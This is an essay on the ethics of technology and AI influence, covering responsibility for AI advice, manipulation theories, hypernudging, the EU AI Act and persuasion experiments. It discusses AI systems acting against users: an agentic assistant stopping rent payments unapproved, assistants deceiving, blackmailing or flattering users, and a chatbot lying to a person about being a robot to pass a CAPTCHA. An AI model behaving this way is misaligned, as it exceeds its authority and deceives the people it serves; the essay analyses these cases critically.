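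To supplement the ethics of individual action, he proposes "structural ethics", which studies how people and things together produce good or bad results. He calls anything that helps determine a moral outcome, or how morally someone behaves, a "moral factor". Moral factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental positive one. Oil on the road is a negative factor, and whether it is intentional depends on how it got there.

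Brey's main example is a system of security cameras in a public place. Whether it protects people's privacy depends on the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. Someone who studied only the camera, or only the operator's conscience, would miss most of this. A structural analysis involves describing how the parts work together, evaluating the result and recommending changes. It can also help assign responsibility when many people have contributed to an outcome, though Brey holds only humans responsible.

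This seems a better starting point than either shared agency or neutral tools, but a list of factors is not enough to determine how responsible each person is. That also depends on what they could have foreseen and what they could have changed.

### Bad advice about the rent

Suppose a tenant's heating breaks down in January and his landlord ignores two letters. The tenant asks his AI assistant what to do, and it confidently tells him that he may stop paying rent until the heating works. That might be good advice in some places, but where he lives, withholding rent is grounds for eviction, and the landlord evicts him. Nobody at the company that made the assistant wanted this, but its engineers had trained the assistant to give direct answers because users preferred them to cautious ones.

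On Verbeek's account, the assistant helped the tenant see an unpleasant dispute as one in which he was entitled to stop paying. The decision came from both the tenant and the assistant, though only the tenant and the company can take responsibility for it. This account describes well how he reached his decision, but it doesn't help anyone work out who should pay his next deposit.

Peterson and Spahn would judge the tenant for withholding the rent, the landlord for evicting him and the company for releasing the product. The assistant's error affects all of these judgments but is not itself anyone's wrongdoing. For example, it counts against the release and makes the tenant's mistake easier to excuse.

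Illies and Meijers would ask how the company changed the tenant's options. He could always have stopped paying, but the advice made this much more attractive by making it look safe. It also made checking with a tenants' association look unnecessary. This matters for his share of the responsibility, because although he should perhaps have checked before risking his home, the company chose a tone for the answer that discouraged him from checking.

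In Brey's terms, the assistant was an accidental negative factor, since neither its designers nor its user intended the result. The analysis would also cover the preference for direct answers, the differences between local housing laws, and the landlord's silence. A likely recommendation is that the assistant ask where a tenant lives before discussing rent.

If a tester had warned the company the previous autumn that the assistant mixed up the housing laws of different places, and the company had put off fixing it, the company would bear far more responsibility. The assistant would still be an accidental factor, because the company did not want anyone evicted. "Accidental" covers both harm that nobody could have expected and harm that somebody expected and ignored, so Brey's classification needs a separate question about what people knew. Second-order responsibility handles the difference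 more easily, provided it depends on what a designer could reasonably have foreseen as well as what they intended.

### Systems that select their own actions

Suppose instead that the tenant had given the assistant access to his bank account and told it to sort out the heating. The assistant writes to the landlord, waits a week and stops the rent payment. The tenant finds out when the eviction notice arrives. Neither he nor any engineer decided to withhold the rent.

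Peterson and Spahn's description of technology as passive fits this case badly. The people who built and sold the assistant were active, but the software that selected the step was also active in an ordinary sense. Their neutrality thesis can still hold, because it requires only that the assistant is not a moral agent and bears no responsibility. Illies and Meijers leave open whether people will one day attribute agency to advanced machines, and they warn against confusing agency with unpredictability; the weather, for example, is often unpredictable but is not an agent.

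Brey applied his three conditions to intelligent machines in 2014. He assumed that some would become capable of moral deliberation, though most at the time were not, and thought people could easily come to expect decent behaviour from them. But he thought such machines failed the third condition, responsibility, because they had no free will and could not feel pleasure or pain, and so could not experience blame. He suggested calling a machine that met only the first two conditions a "quasi-moral agent".

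AI assistants have since come closer to this description. The tenant could have asked his assistant whether it was sure about the law, and it might have given reasons or corrected itself. So Brey's contrast between arguing with a person and rebuilding a speed bump no longer separates people from all artefacts. People dispute whether the assistant deliberates or only produces text that looks like deliberation, but it can certainly exchange reasons with a user.

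It is less clear that the assistant could answer for the eviction. Brey distinguishes two justifications for blame. One is that wrongdoers deserve it, and it is hard to see what an assistant that cannot suffer or lose anything could deserve. The other is that blame leads to better behaviour in future. An assistant may change its advice after criticism, but better behaviour is not enough, since repairing a faulty thermostat also produces it and nobody calls that blame. The second justification needs at least the further condition that the criticised party understands what it did wrong, which leads back to the dispute about deliberation.

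Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argued in 2026 that some AI systems are centres of power in their own right. If they are right, a system can have a great deal of power over people without being able to answer for its effects on them, which makes it more important to find the humans who can. Siegler's joke about blaming his AI agent works because everybody knows he gave the agent access to the inbox.

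The tenant gave the assistant access to his account, and the company let it stop payments without asking him. Both knew it would take steps they had not approved one by one. People use such systems to avoid deciding every step, so not having chosen to stop the rent is a poor excuse for either of them. The company's excuse is weaker because it could test the assistant on thousands of disputes, while the tenant had only his own.

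Requiring the tenant's approval for every step would make it clearer who decided, but it might not make the decisions much better. Someone who has approved forty harmless steps may well approve the next without reading it, and the company can foresee that too. Some harms will also be impossible to predict with reasonable care. There may be no one to blame for them, although a court or legislature could still decide that the company should pay.

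### Technology designed to improve people

If designers are responsible for their influence on people, it seems natural to ask them to make that influence good. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis called for such a "moralisation" of devices. FutureLearn's course reports that critics attacked the idea, mainly because they feared for human freedom. Even Verbeek admits that steering people with technology brings Orwell's Big Brother to mind.

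Brey (2006) describes a law that required cars to have a mechanism forcing drivers to wear their seat belts. Many drivers had it illegally removed, and some people went to court, arguing that it violated their civil liberties. The law was repealed after these protests, but wearing a seat belt remained compulsory. So at least some of the anger seems to have been about a machine enforcing the rule.

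The democratic objection to such designs concerns both freedom and who decides. A legislature debates a law in public, and citizens can break it, challenge it in court or vote out the people who passed it. A company can change people's behaviour through a design without asking anyone, and those affected may never notice. Even if the change does them good, they have had no say in what counts as good. *Beauvoir versus Behavior Change* describes the resulting dilemma for designers, in which products that control people seem necessary because people resist giving up freedom for the good of society. Proposals for dealing with this dilemma range from technocratic to democratic.

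Verbeek's reply rests on his view that freedom cannot mean the absence of influence. In *Technology design as experimental ethics* (2013), he writes that opposing technology's influence makes as little sense as opposing gravity or language. He takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied sexual ethics in ancient Greece and Rome. According to Foucault, the ancients shaped their passions rather than denying them or obeying a fixed list of prohibitions, and in doing so made themselves into a certain kind of person.

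Verbeek thinks people can treat technology in the same way. Expectant parents cannot choose to live in a world without ultrasound. But they can use it only to find out the due date, or have a risk estimated so they can prepare for a sick child, while refusing the invasive test. They can also have every test because they have thought about it and want to know, or decline ultrasound altogether. On this view, freedom is the practice of dealing with influences deliberately. In the symposium, Peterson called this Newspeak, after the official language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because "freedom" no longer had its usual meaning. Verbeek answered that he was drawing on Foucault and on Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished between freedom from interference and freedom to live in a certain way.

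The reply that some influence is unavoidable works well against the claim that designed influence spoils a freedom that would otherwise be complete. Drivers who resent speed cameras, for example, were already influenced by fast cars and wide roads. But the reply does not justify any particular influence, and people may still object to specific influences.

A design can also remove the conditions people need to practise freedom. The parents in Verbeek's example know about the scan and can refuse it. A driver whose car will not exceed the speed limit can form an attitude to the limiter but can do little else about it. Even a prisoner can take a thoughtful attitude to his cell, so if such an attitude were enough for freedom, the idea of freedom would be no use for criticising prisons. Verbeek clearly wants more, since he says that people should be able to change how technology affects them and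 that they may still reject a technology. Whether they can do so depends on the design and on who controls it.

Foucault's idea does not settle who should decide either. It concerns what a person does with the influences on her life, but the democratic objection is about who may impose them on everyone. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology*, which follows Verbeek closely, recognises this and asks designers to make hidden influences explicit and to seek enough democratic support for them. That answer is sensible, but it accepts the objection and leaves open how much support is enough, and whose. Although Verbeek has shown that designers cannot avoid influencing people, he has not established what entitles them to decide how people should improve.

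The maker of an AI assistant might want its users to be more patient, and so have the assistant hold any angry message until the next morning. A user who knows about the delay can keep it, shorten it or switch it off, and she may come to value it for helping her control her temper. Another user may have no idea why his complaint to his landlord arrived a day late. Neither user had a say in whether the company should teach patience, which may be the wrong thing to teach someone whose heating is off in January.

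## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation by machines

Philosophers classify influence partly by its method, because two methods can have the same result but differ greatly in how they treat a person. For example, an assistant might delay two users' angry messages for the same length of time when only one of them knows about the delay. The other user has an extra complaint, because the company behind the assistant influenced him in a way he could not see.

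Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. Nudging, which they mention only in passing, makes a sixth kind. Suppose a man has until Friday to decide whether to pay €240 for another year of his AI assistant, and the company that makes it would like him to renew. The assistant could influence this one decision in all six ways:

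- Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to consider. The assistant shows him that he used the paid features on 140 days last year and lists what he would lose.
- Nudging changes how options appear without forbidding any or changing their cost much. The assistant shows him a renewal form with the "Renew" box already ticked, and he can untick it.
- Manipulation, in typical cases, gets round a person's reasoning or exploits its weak points. The assistant has learned that he agrees to things when he feels inadequate, so it brings up the renewal just after a bad appraisal at work and remarks that successful people invest in themselves.
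- Deception leads a person to believe something false. The assistant tells him that the price will double on Saturday, when it won't.
- Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. The assistant threatens to send his private conversations to his employer.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. His tax return is due at midnight and he can't finish it without the assistant, so the company raises the price to €900 for him alone.

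Deception and manipulation overlap. Some philosophers count deception as a form of manipulation, while others do the reverse. Exploitation can leave both sides better off. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of someone dying of thirst in a desert who buys water at a very high price from a person with plenty. The buyer gains from the deal, but it is still exploitation because the seller profits unfairly from the buyer's need.

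People object least to rational persuasion, because it respects their ability to decide for themselves. But a good argument can still do harm, and the philosopher Akhlaghi thinks it can also wrong someone. Some choices, such as whether to become a parent, change what a person values. Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to discover who they will become by making such choices. If so, an assistant might wrong a user by persuading her to have a child, even with good arguments. This seems most plausible when she never asked for its opinion.

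### Reasons to object to influence

Sorting influences into kinds does not settle which are wrong. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) start from the view that influence is acceptable unless some property makes it wrong. They searched the literature for such properties and grouped twelve under five headings, whose initials give the framework its name.

| Heading | Influence may be unethical if | Example from the renewal |
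|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | the person is not fully aware of the intent or of the means | He doesn't know why the subject came up after his appraisal |
| Harm | it causes harm | He renews and can't pay his electricity bill |
| Agency | it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason or is impossible to resist | He renews to keep his conversations private |
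| Privacy | it breaks an assumed agreement about personal information or involves mass surveillance | The company searched his conversations for signs of self-doubt |
| Exogeneity | it serves outside interests instead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another | He pays €240 for something he hardly uses |

None of the twelve is decisive. For example, a salary attaches an offer to an option, and most people consider that an acceptable way to get someone to work. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also describe a stroke rehabilitation robot that might benefit patients by hiding their true progress.

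The list lets the man make a specific complaint without first defining manipulation, but he can't use it to judge how much each complaint should count. He could object under the last heading even to an honest argument for renewing, because it serves the company's interests, yet hardly anyone would want to forbid such an argument. Gabriel and colleagues suggest also considering the relationship. People expect a shop to advertise to them, but they may not expect it from an assistant they treat as a friend or therapist, so the same sales pitch can be more influential and harder to justify when it comes from the assistant.

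### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is the hardest of the six kinds to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a common idea that manipulation bypasses the target's rational deliberation. This fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people popularly imagine them, but taken literally it excludes most of what people call manipulation. Someone who gives in to nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip has usually thought a good deal about the decision.

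The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a looser version, in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This covers guilt trips, but it leaves open how much engagement is sufficient. A passenger who shouts "Stop!" at a driver prompts hardly any reflection, but nobody would call the shout manipulative. So the looser version also needs an account of when people are entitled to a chance to reflect.

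Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a second account, which identifies manipulation with hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they mean influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why people feel like puppets when they discover they have been manipulated. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A man blackmailed by an AI assistant, for example, knows what the blackmail is meant to make him do and why he gives in.

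Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes done openly. In one example, which he takes from fellow philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although she may have understood exactly what he was doing.

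Janice's father seems neither to have coerced her nor just to have given her a bad reason. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that an open guilt trip is not manipulation, because he coerced her if she could not resist it, and she gave in to a bad reason if she could. But he did not coerce her, since going to New York and putting up with his mood was an acceptable alternative. And saying that she gave in to a bad reason leaves out that he spent a weekend making that reason feel weightier than it was.

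Klenk also objects that on the hidden-influence account, whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on whether the customer sees through him. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman does. This objection is weaker than the example of Janice, because deception also depends on how the other person responds. A liar whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive, though he is no less to blame.

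Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. A manipulator can plan in great detail and still be careless in this sense. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses "indifference" instead, because "careless" had made readers think of lazy people.

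One consequence is that even a good argument can be manipulative. Klenk mentions the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects this to win her the election, and who would use slogans or threats if they worked better.

Klenk's definition also applies to many sales pitches and to parents who distract a small child instead of explaining things. He accepts this, since he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. His position is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful as a warning. If most selling is manipulative, users who learn that an assistant manipulates them have learned little about whether they should stop using it.

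Klenk applies the definition to the meditation app Headspace by asking whether its designers would have chosen its reminders even if these had not shown users any reason to be mindful. He writes that a "no" would make the reminders manipulative, but this looks like a slip. By his own definition, a "yes" would count against the designers, because it would mean that they wanted the reminders to work whether or not users learned anything from them.

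### The android, the father and the flatterer

In the film *Ex Machina*, a software engineer called Caleb meets Ava, an android whose creator keeps her locked up. She pretends to love him, he helps her escape, and she leaves him to die. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because Caleb doesn't know that her affection is false. Ava less clearly bypasses his reason, since he thinks about whether and how to help her, and reasons properly from a false belief that she gave him. The bypassing account covers this case only if it is loose enough to count giving someone false information to reason from.

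Klenk's account most clearly explains what Ava does wrong. Caleb may have had a good reason to free her, since she was a prisoner. But she pretended to love him to get him to open the door, and she would have done so whether or not the pretense showed him any reason to open it.

Suppose Janice's father openly says, "I'm telling you this to make you feel guilty, because I want you to stay at home." He hides nothing about his influence, so on the second account he is not manipulating her. On the bypassing account, he may be, depending on whether guilt makes her unable to think about anything else. Her parents' fear is a genuine, though perhaps weak, reason to stay, and feeling some guilt could be a way of taking it seriously.

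Klenk says the original story is manipulation on his own account, but this is less obvious than he suggests. In the story, Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents so much. If he keeps mentioning their fear so that she will see it as a reason, he overestimates that reason but isn't indifferent to her reasons. But if he would have been just as willing to hide her passport, Klenk's description fits him.

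The third case is an assistant that flatters people, though nobody at the company that built it intended this. During training, human raters compared its answers and tended to prefer the ones that praised them. It now tells a woman that her plan for a café is brilliant, although the plan leaves out the rent.

She may not realise that praise from this assistant is worth little, so its influence is hidden from her in one sense. But nobody hid it, and some defenders of the hidden-influence account require an intention to hide the influence. It is also unclear whether the praise bypasses her reason, since it might make her less likely to check the figures, or she might enjoy it and check them anyway.

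On the indifference account, whether the assistant's praise is manipulative depends on why the assistant produces it. If the raters had rewarded praise only for good plans, the compliment would be some evidence that the user's plan to open a café is good. A researcher can test this by giving the assistant a strong plan and a hopeless one. If it calls both brilliant, its praise does not depend on whether the user has any reason to open a café.

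| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava and Caleb | Only on a loose version | Yes | Yes |
| Father who declares his aim | If guilt prevents her from thinking | No | If any effective method would have done |
| Flattering assistant | If praise stops her checking | Doubtful, since nobody hid it | If it praises good and bad plans alike |

The indifference account seems the most useful of the three for AI systems, because engineers can investigate what a system responds to without knowing what anyone was thinking. Its weakness is its breadth, so finding a system manipulative in Klenk's sense should lead to a further question, such as which of the SHAPE objections apply.

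### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

Fogg's view that machines have no intentions of their own leads to a short argument about manipulation:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention.
2. Machines have no intentions.
3. So machines cannot manipulate anyone.

Even if this argument is sound, people can still use machines to manipulate each other. A company that instructs its assistant to play on a customer's self-doubt manipulates him, just as it would if it did the same thing in a letter. The argument matters most for cases like the flattering assistant, where nobody wanted the result.

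Klenk rejects the first premise. In a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, he argues that the relevant distinction is between accidental and non-accidental influence. YouTube's recommender system maximises the time that people spend on the site. Saying that it "wants" them to stay is a metaphor, but it does optimise for keeping them there, so its influence on them is not accidental. He makes the same point about subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. Their design has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any particular designer intended this.

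Klenk's second argument, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the victim. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a machine that tricks Othello into believing his wife has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would have the same defect whether Iago was a person or a machine, so people can be victims of manipulation by something that has no intentions. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way.

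The story about Iago is persuasive, but the conclusion is too broad. A man who buys a stronger lock only because he was burgled does so because of an injustice, but nobody manipulated him. Klenk requires the injustice to explain the behaviour "in the relevant sense", but admits that he has not fully worked out what that sense is.

Defenders of the first premise can also point to things that have a function but don't seem to manipulate anyone at all. A speed bump has the function of slowing drivers down, and the council that installed it probably didn't care whether it made them aware of any reason to protect children, as long as they braked. If having a function is enough for manipulation, the bump manipulates every driver on the road. Klenk could accept this and add that it is harmless, since he allows that even coercion may be a form of manipulation. But most people use the word as an accusation,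 which requires someone who can answer it.

The second premise has become harder to defend as AI systems have begun to plan. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues quote a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Gabriel and colleagues describe a chatbot that seems to meet this definition. To complete its task, it had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The chatbot reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then got a person to solve the puzzle.

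A sceptic can answer that the chatbot produced the kind of text a scheming person would write, which is not the same as scheming. The definition is also so broad that a chess program counts as intending to trap its opponent's queen, because it calculates how its moves affect its chance of winning. Some people will accept that, but others will conclude that the definition leaves out what matters about intentions, perhaps consciousness or caring about the result.

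In his 2021 article, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons, and so could not aim to reveal reasons. This was in tension with the first half of his own definition of manipulation, which requires an aim to make a person do something. A machine that cannot aim at anything does not meet that requirement. His later account in terms of functions avoids the problem. A system that engineers have trained to show people relevant reasons could have that function, just as a recommender system has the function of keeping people watching.

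The two premises are weak in different cases. When an agent plans a lie to get a task done, it is hard to deny that it had something like an intention. The flattering assistant may have no plan at all, so the dispute there is about whether manipulation needs one. Whether or not the assistant manipulated the woman with the café, its praise was worthless as advice.

### Nudges that keep changing

People who defend nudges often say that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Since one figure has to come first, the surgeon may as well choose the order that helps the patient.

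This has the same weakness as Verbeek's similar defence of moralising technology, because neither justifies any particular influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on his way to a job interview, in an underground train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. The crowding doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

A second defence is that nudges are easy to resist. The man can untick the "Renew" box in a moment. This defence is weaker for nudges that people don't notice. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch, so drivers feel they are speeding up and instinctively slow down. Still, the lines are the same for everybody and stay where they are. A driver who has read about them can recognise them the next time, and anyone who objects can photograph them and complain.

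The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a nudge that uses large amounts of data to adapt continually to each person. Simion (2025), in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, contrasts it with the classic nudge, which is fixed and visible. Gabriel and colleagues describe a possible case in an online casino. The software identifies likely gambling addicts from how often they bet and how much their bets vary, then offers them a free bet whenever their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave.

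Each version of a hypernudge may be as easy to resist as a ticked box, but the whole series is harder to resist. Suppose the assistant tries a different approach to the man's renewal on each of the 30 days before the deadline, and each has a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that he holds out for the whole month is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If the software learns from the first ten days and raises its chance to 15% for the other twenty, the probability falls to about 1%. Repeating a fixed nudge has less effect, since a man who has noticed the ticked box once will probably untick it every time.

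These numbers are invented, and real approaches would not be independent, since someone who has refused twenty times may be unlikely to accept any approach. But the example shows why "he could have said no" is a weaker defence of a hypernudge. He could have refused on any given day, but the company needs him to say yes only once. The software can also use his refusals to identify which approaches to drop.

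Personalisation also makes it harder for users to help each other. One customer can warn the rest about a pre-ticked box that everyone sees. But when the software shows each customer something different, each may take the offer for a coincidence, and a journalist who opens an account will see only what the software shows to journalists.

Simion thinks that hypernudging makes manipulation feel like freedom and threatens people's ability to reflect at all. His examples suggest this is too sweeping. He counts the language app Duolingo as hypernudging because it adjusts the order and pace of lessons to each learner, but a good private tutor does that as well. Navigation apps are a better example. When they send drivers down quiet streets to save time, the people who live there get the noise and pollution without any say. The software adapts continually in both examples, so continual adaptation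 alone cannot be what is wrong. It seems to matter more whose goal the software pursues and whether the people it affects can change or stop it. How well personalised influence works is an empirical question.

### When a response is voluntary

The Dutch philosopher Jilles Smids has proposed that a person responds voluntarily to persuasive technology if and only if they act intentionally and are free from controlling influences, which include coercion and manipulation. The man who renews to keep his conversations private acts intentionally, but under a controlling influence. If he instead presses "Continue" without noticing the ticked box, he is under no great pressure, but he doesn't renew intentionally.

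The painted lines on the motorway probably fail the first condition, since drivers slow down by instinct. This shows that an involuntary response can be good, at least where the alternative is a crash. Latour's seat-belt alarm is a borderline case. He fastened his belt on purpose, but mainly to stop the noise, and it is debatable whether twenty seconds of noise is enough to control somebody.

Hypernudges usually meet the first condition, because the man who finally taps "Renew" on the thirtieth day means to do it. Whether they meet the second depends partly on which of the three accounts of manipulation is right, and partly on whether the judgement covers only the last message or the whole month. Judging the whole month seems better, for the same reason that people judge nagging by the whole weekend rather than by one remark.

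### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gabriel and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that is close to the final text. The ban covers selling, supplying and using an AI system, and it applies only if all of the following elements are present:

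- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The Act gives no definition of manipulation. The subliminal part may matter little in practice, as Gabriel and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found almost no effect of subliminal messages on behaviour.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. Either is enough, so a company cannot escape by showing that it never wanted the distortion.
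- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A false price rise would do so. Placing "Renew" above "Cancel" probably would not.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. This is Latour's comparison again, now as something that an authority has to establish.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to. The word "reasonably" was not in the 2023 draft.

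The last element excludes many cases. If the assistant lies about the price and the man wastes €240, he has a good complaint under EU consumer law, which has long banned false claims that an offer is about to end. But he would struggle to show significant harm under the AI Act. His case would be stronger if the same lie had led him to empty his savings. The Act's preamble allows for harms that build up over time, which could matter for a hypernudge that harms someone a little every day.

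Of the three accounts, the prohibition is closest to the looser version of the one about bypassing reason. Its central test is whether a technique impairs people's ability to decide, whatever the method. The reference to subliminal techniques resembles the hidden-influence account, but the preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of and still cannot control or resist. These could include an open guilt trip, if it were strong enough. Klenk's account is the furthest from the prohibition, because an assistant that influences users without regard to whether it reveals any reasons to them does not violate Article 5(1)(a) as long as they can still make an informed decision.

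The flattering assistant would be a difficult case. Suppose the woman puts €60,000 into the café because the assistant called her plan brilliant, and loses it all. The harm is significant, and she might be able to show that honest advice would have stopped her. According to the preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the technique has to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and the company can say that the flattery was an accident of training. That defence is plausible for the first case, but much less so once customers have reported the problem.

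## How much AI systems change people's decisions

Nobody can observe what the woman who lost €60,000 on her café would have done with a more honest assistant. Researchers instead randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or not, then compare the groups. Large groups should be alike in other ways, so any sizeable difference between them afterwards probably comes from the system. This method estimates the average effect for the people and setting studied, but it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

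### A few minutes of politics with a chatbot

Most of the experiments concern political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest set, three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

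The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points further than in the control group, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them about 6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, equal to three or four points. An average of 9 points could mean everyone moved a little or a few people changed their minds completely.

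The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing them to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But their claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, only 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more convincing. Still, a participant who changed her mind after hearing twenty claims, a third of them false, was not persuaded in a fully rational way.

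Personalisation, the main worry about hypernudges, added surprisingly little. Giving models a participant's initial opinion, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added an average of 0.4 points to a base of 8.5. This is evidence against the idea that a few personal details make arguments irresistible. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's mail for a year and can choose when to make an argument, since these models had much less information and only one conversation.

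Another set of experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Lin and colleagues tested more than 2,300 people in the United States, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets. Participants talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of preference. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that this was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

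These were changes in preference rather than in votes. A Trump supporter who goes from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The comparison with advertising is also rough, because the advertisements were shown to different people in different years.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video more directly. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants. In the first, chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. Other participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case, and a placebo group saw nothing political. The table gives the percentage-point increase, relative to the placebo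 group, in the share of people who took the side being argued.

| | For lower college fees | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |

The minimum-wage video failed to play, so the 5.9 comes from an earlier experiment and is adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots typically wrote over 600 words and could answer objections, while a speaker says perhaps 150 words in a minute. The table shows that a chatbot conversation has a larger effect than a short video, but some of the difference may come from the conversation's length.

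In the second experiment, newer models always argued against the participant's existing view. The increases ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues also told models to use facts, an instruction that had worked well in the British experiments, but found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Both experiments recorded opinions straight after the conversation, so neither measured how much of the change lasted.

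*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved opinions about five points further than these experts did, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But Linch, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), notes that the debaters did as well as the AI once the researchers had coached them and limited the AI to messages as short as theirs. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time. Writing more is still a real advantage, though it would probably be smaller in speech, where a debater doesn't have to type.

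### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and the participants gave it several minutes of attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The field experiment divided 3,160 participants at random into three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the participant's earlier view without saying that this was its aim.
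- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread around their average, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. If answers on a scale of 0 to 100 average 50, with a standard deviation of 25, about two-thirds of people would typically fall between 25 and 75. On that scale, the hidden argument's effect of 0.034 standard deviations would equal less than one point, and the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would equal nine. If opinions follow a bell curve, the smaller shift would move someone from the exact middle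 past about 1% of other people, and the larger shift would move them past 14%.

The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hints. The gap might narrow with time, because the effects of a conversation fade. But even if only 36% of the open conversation's effect lasted, as in the least durable of the British results, what remained would still be nearly four times the effect of the hidden argument.

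The small number has two possible explanations. The policy may rarely have come up. If only one participant in ten mentioned it, and the chatbot moved each of those people by 0.34, the average over everyone would be 0.034. Or the policy may have come up often, but people took little notice of a political remark while they were trying to get something else done. A company could address the first problem by having its chatbot raise the subject, but people might still take little notice.

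Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate. This seems right for subjects like economic policy, which most people can go weeks without discussing. The argument is less reassuring for a café plan or a choice of laptop, where the user raises the subject, wants an answer and may ask several times.

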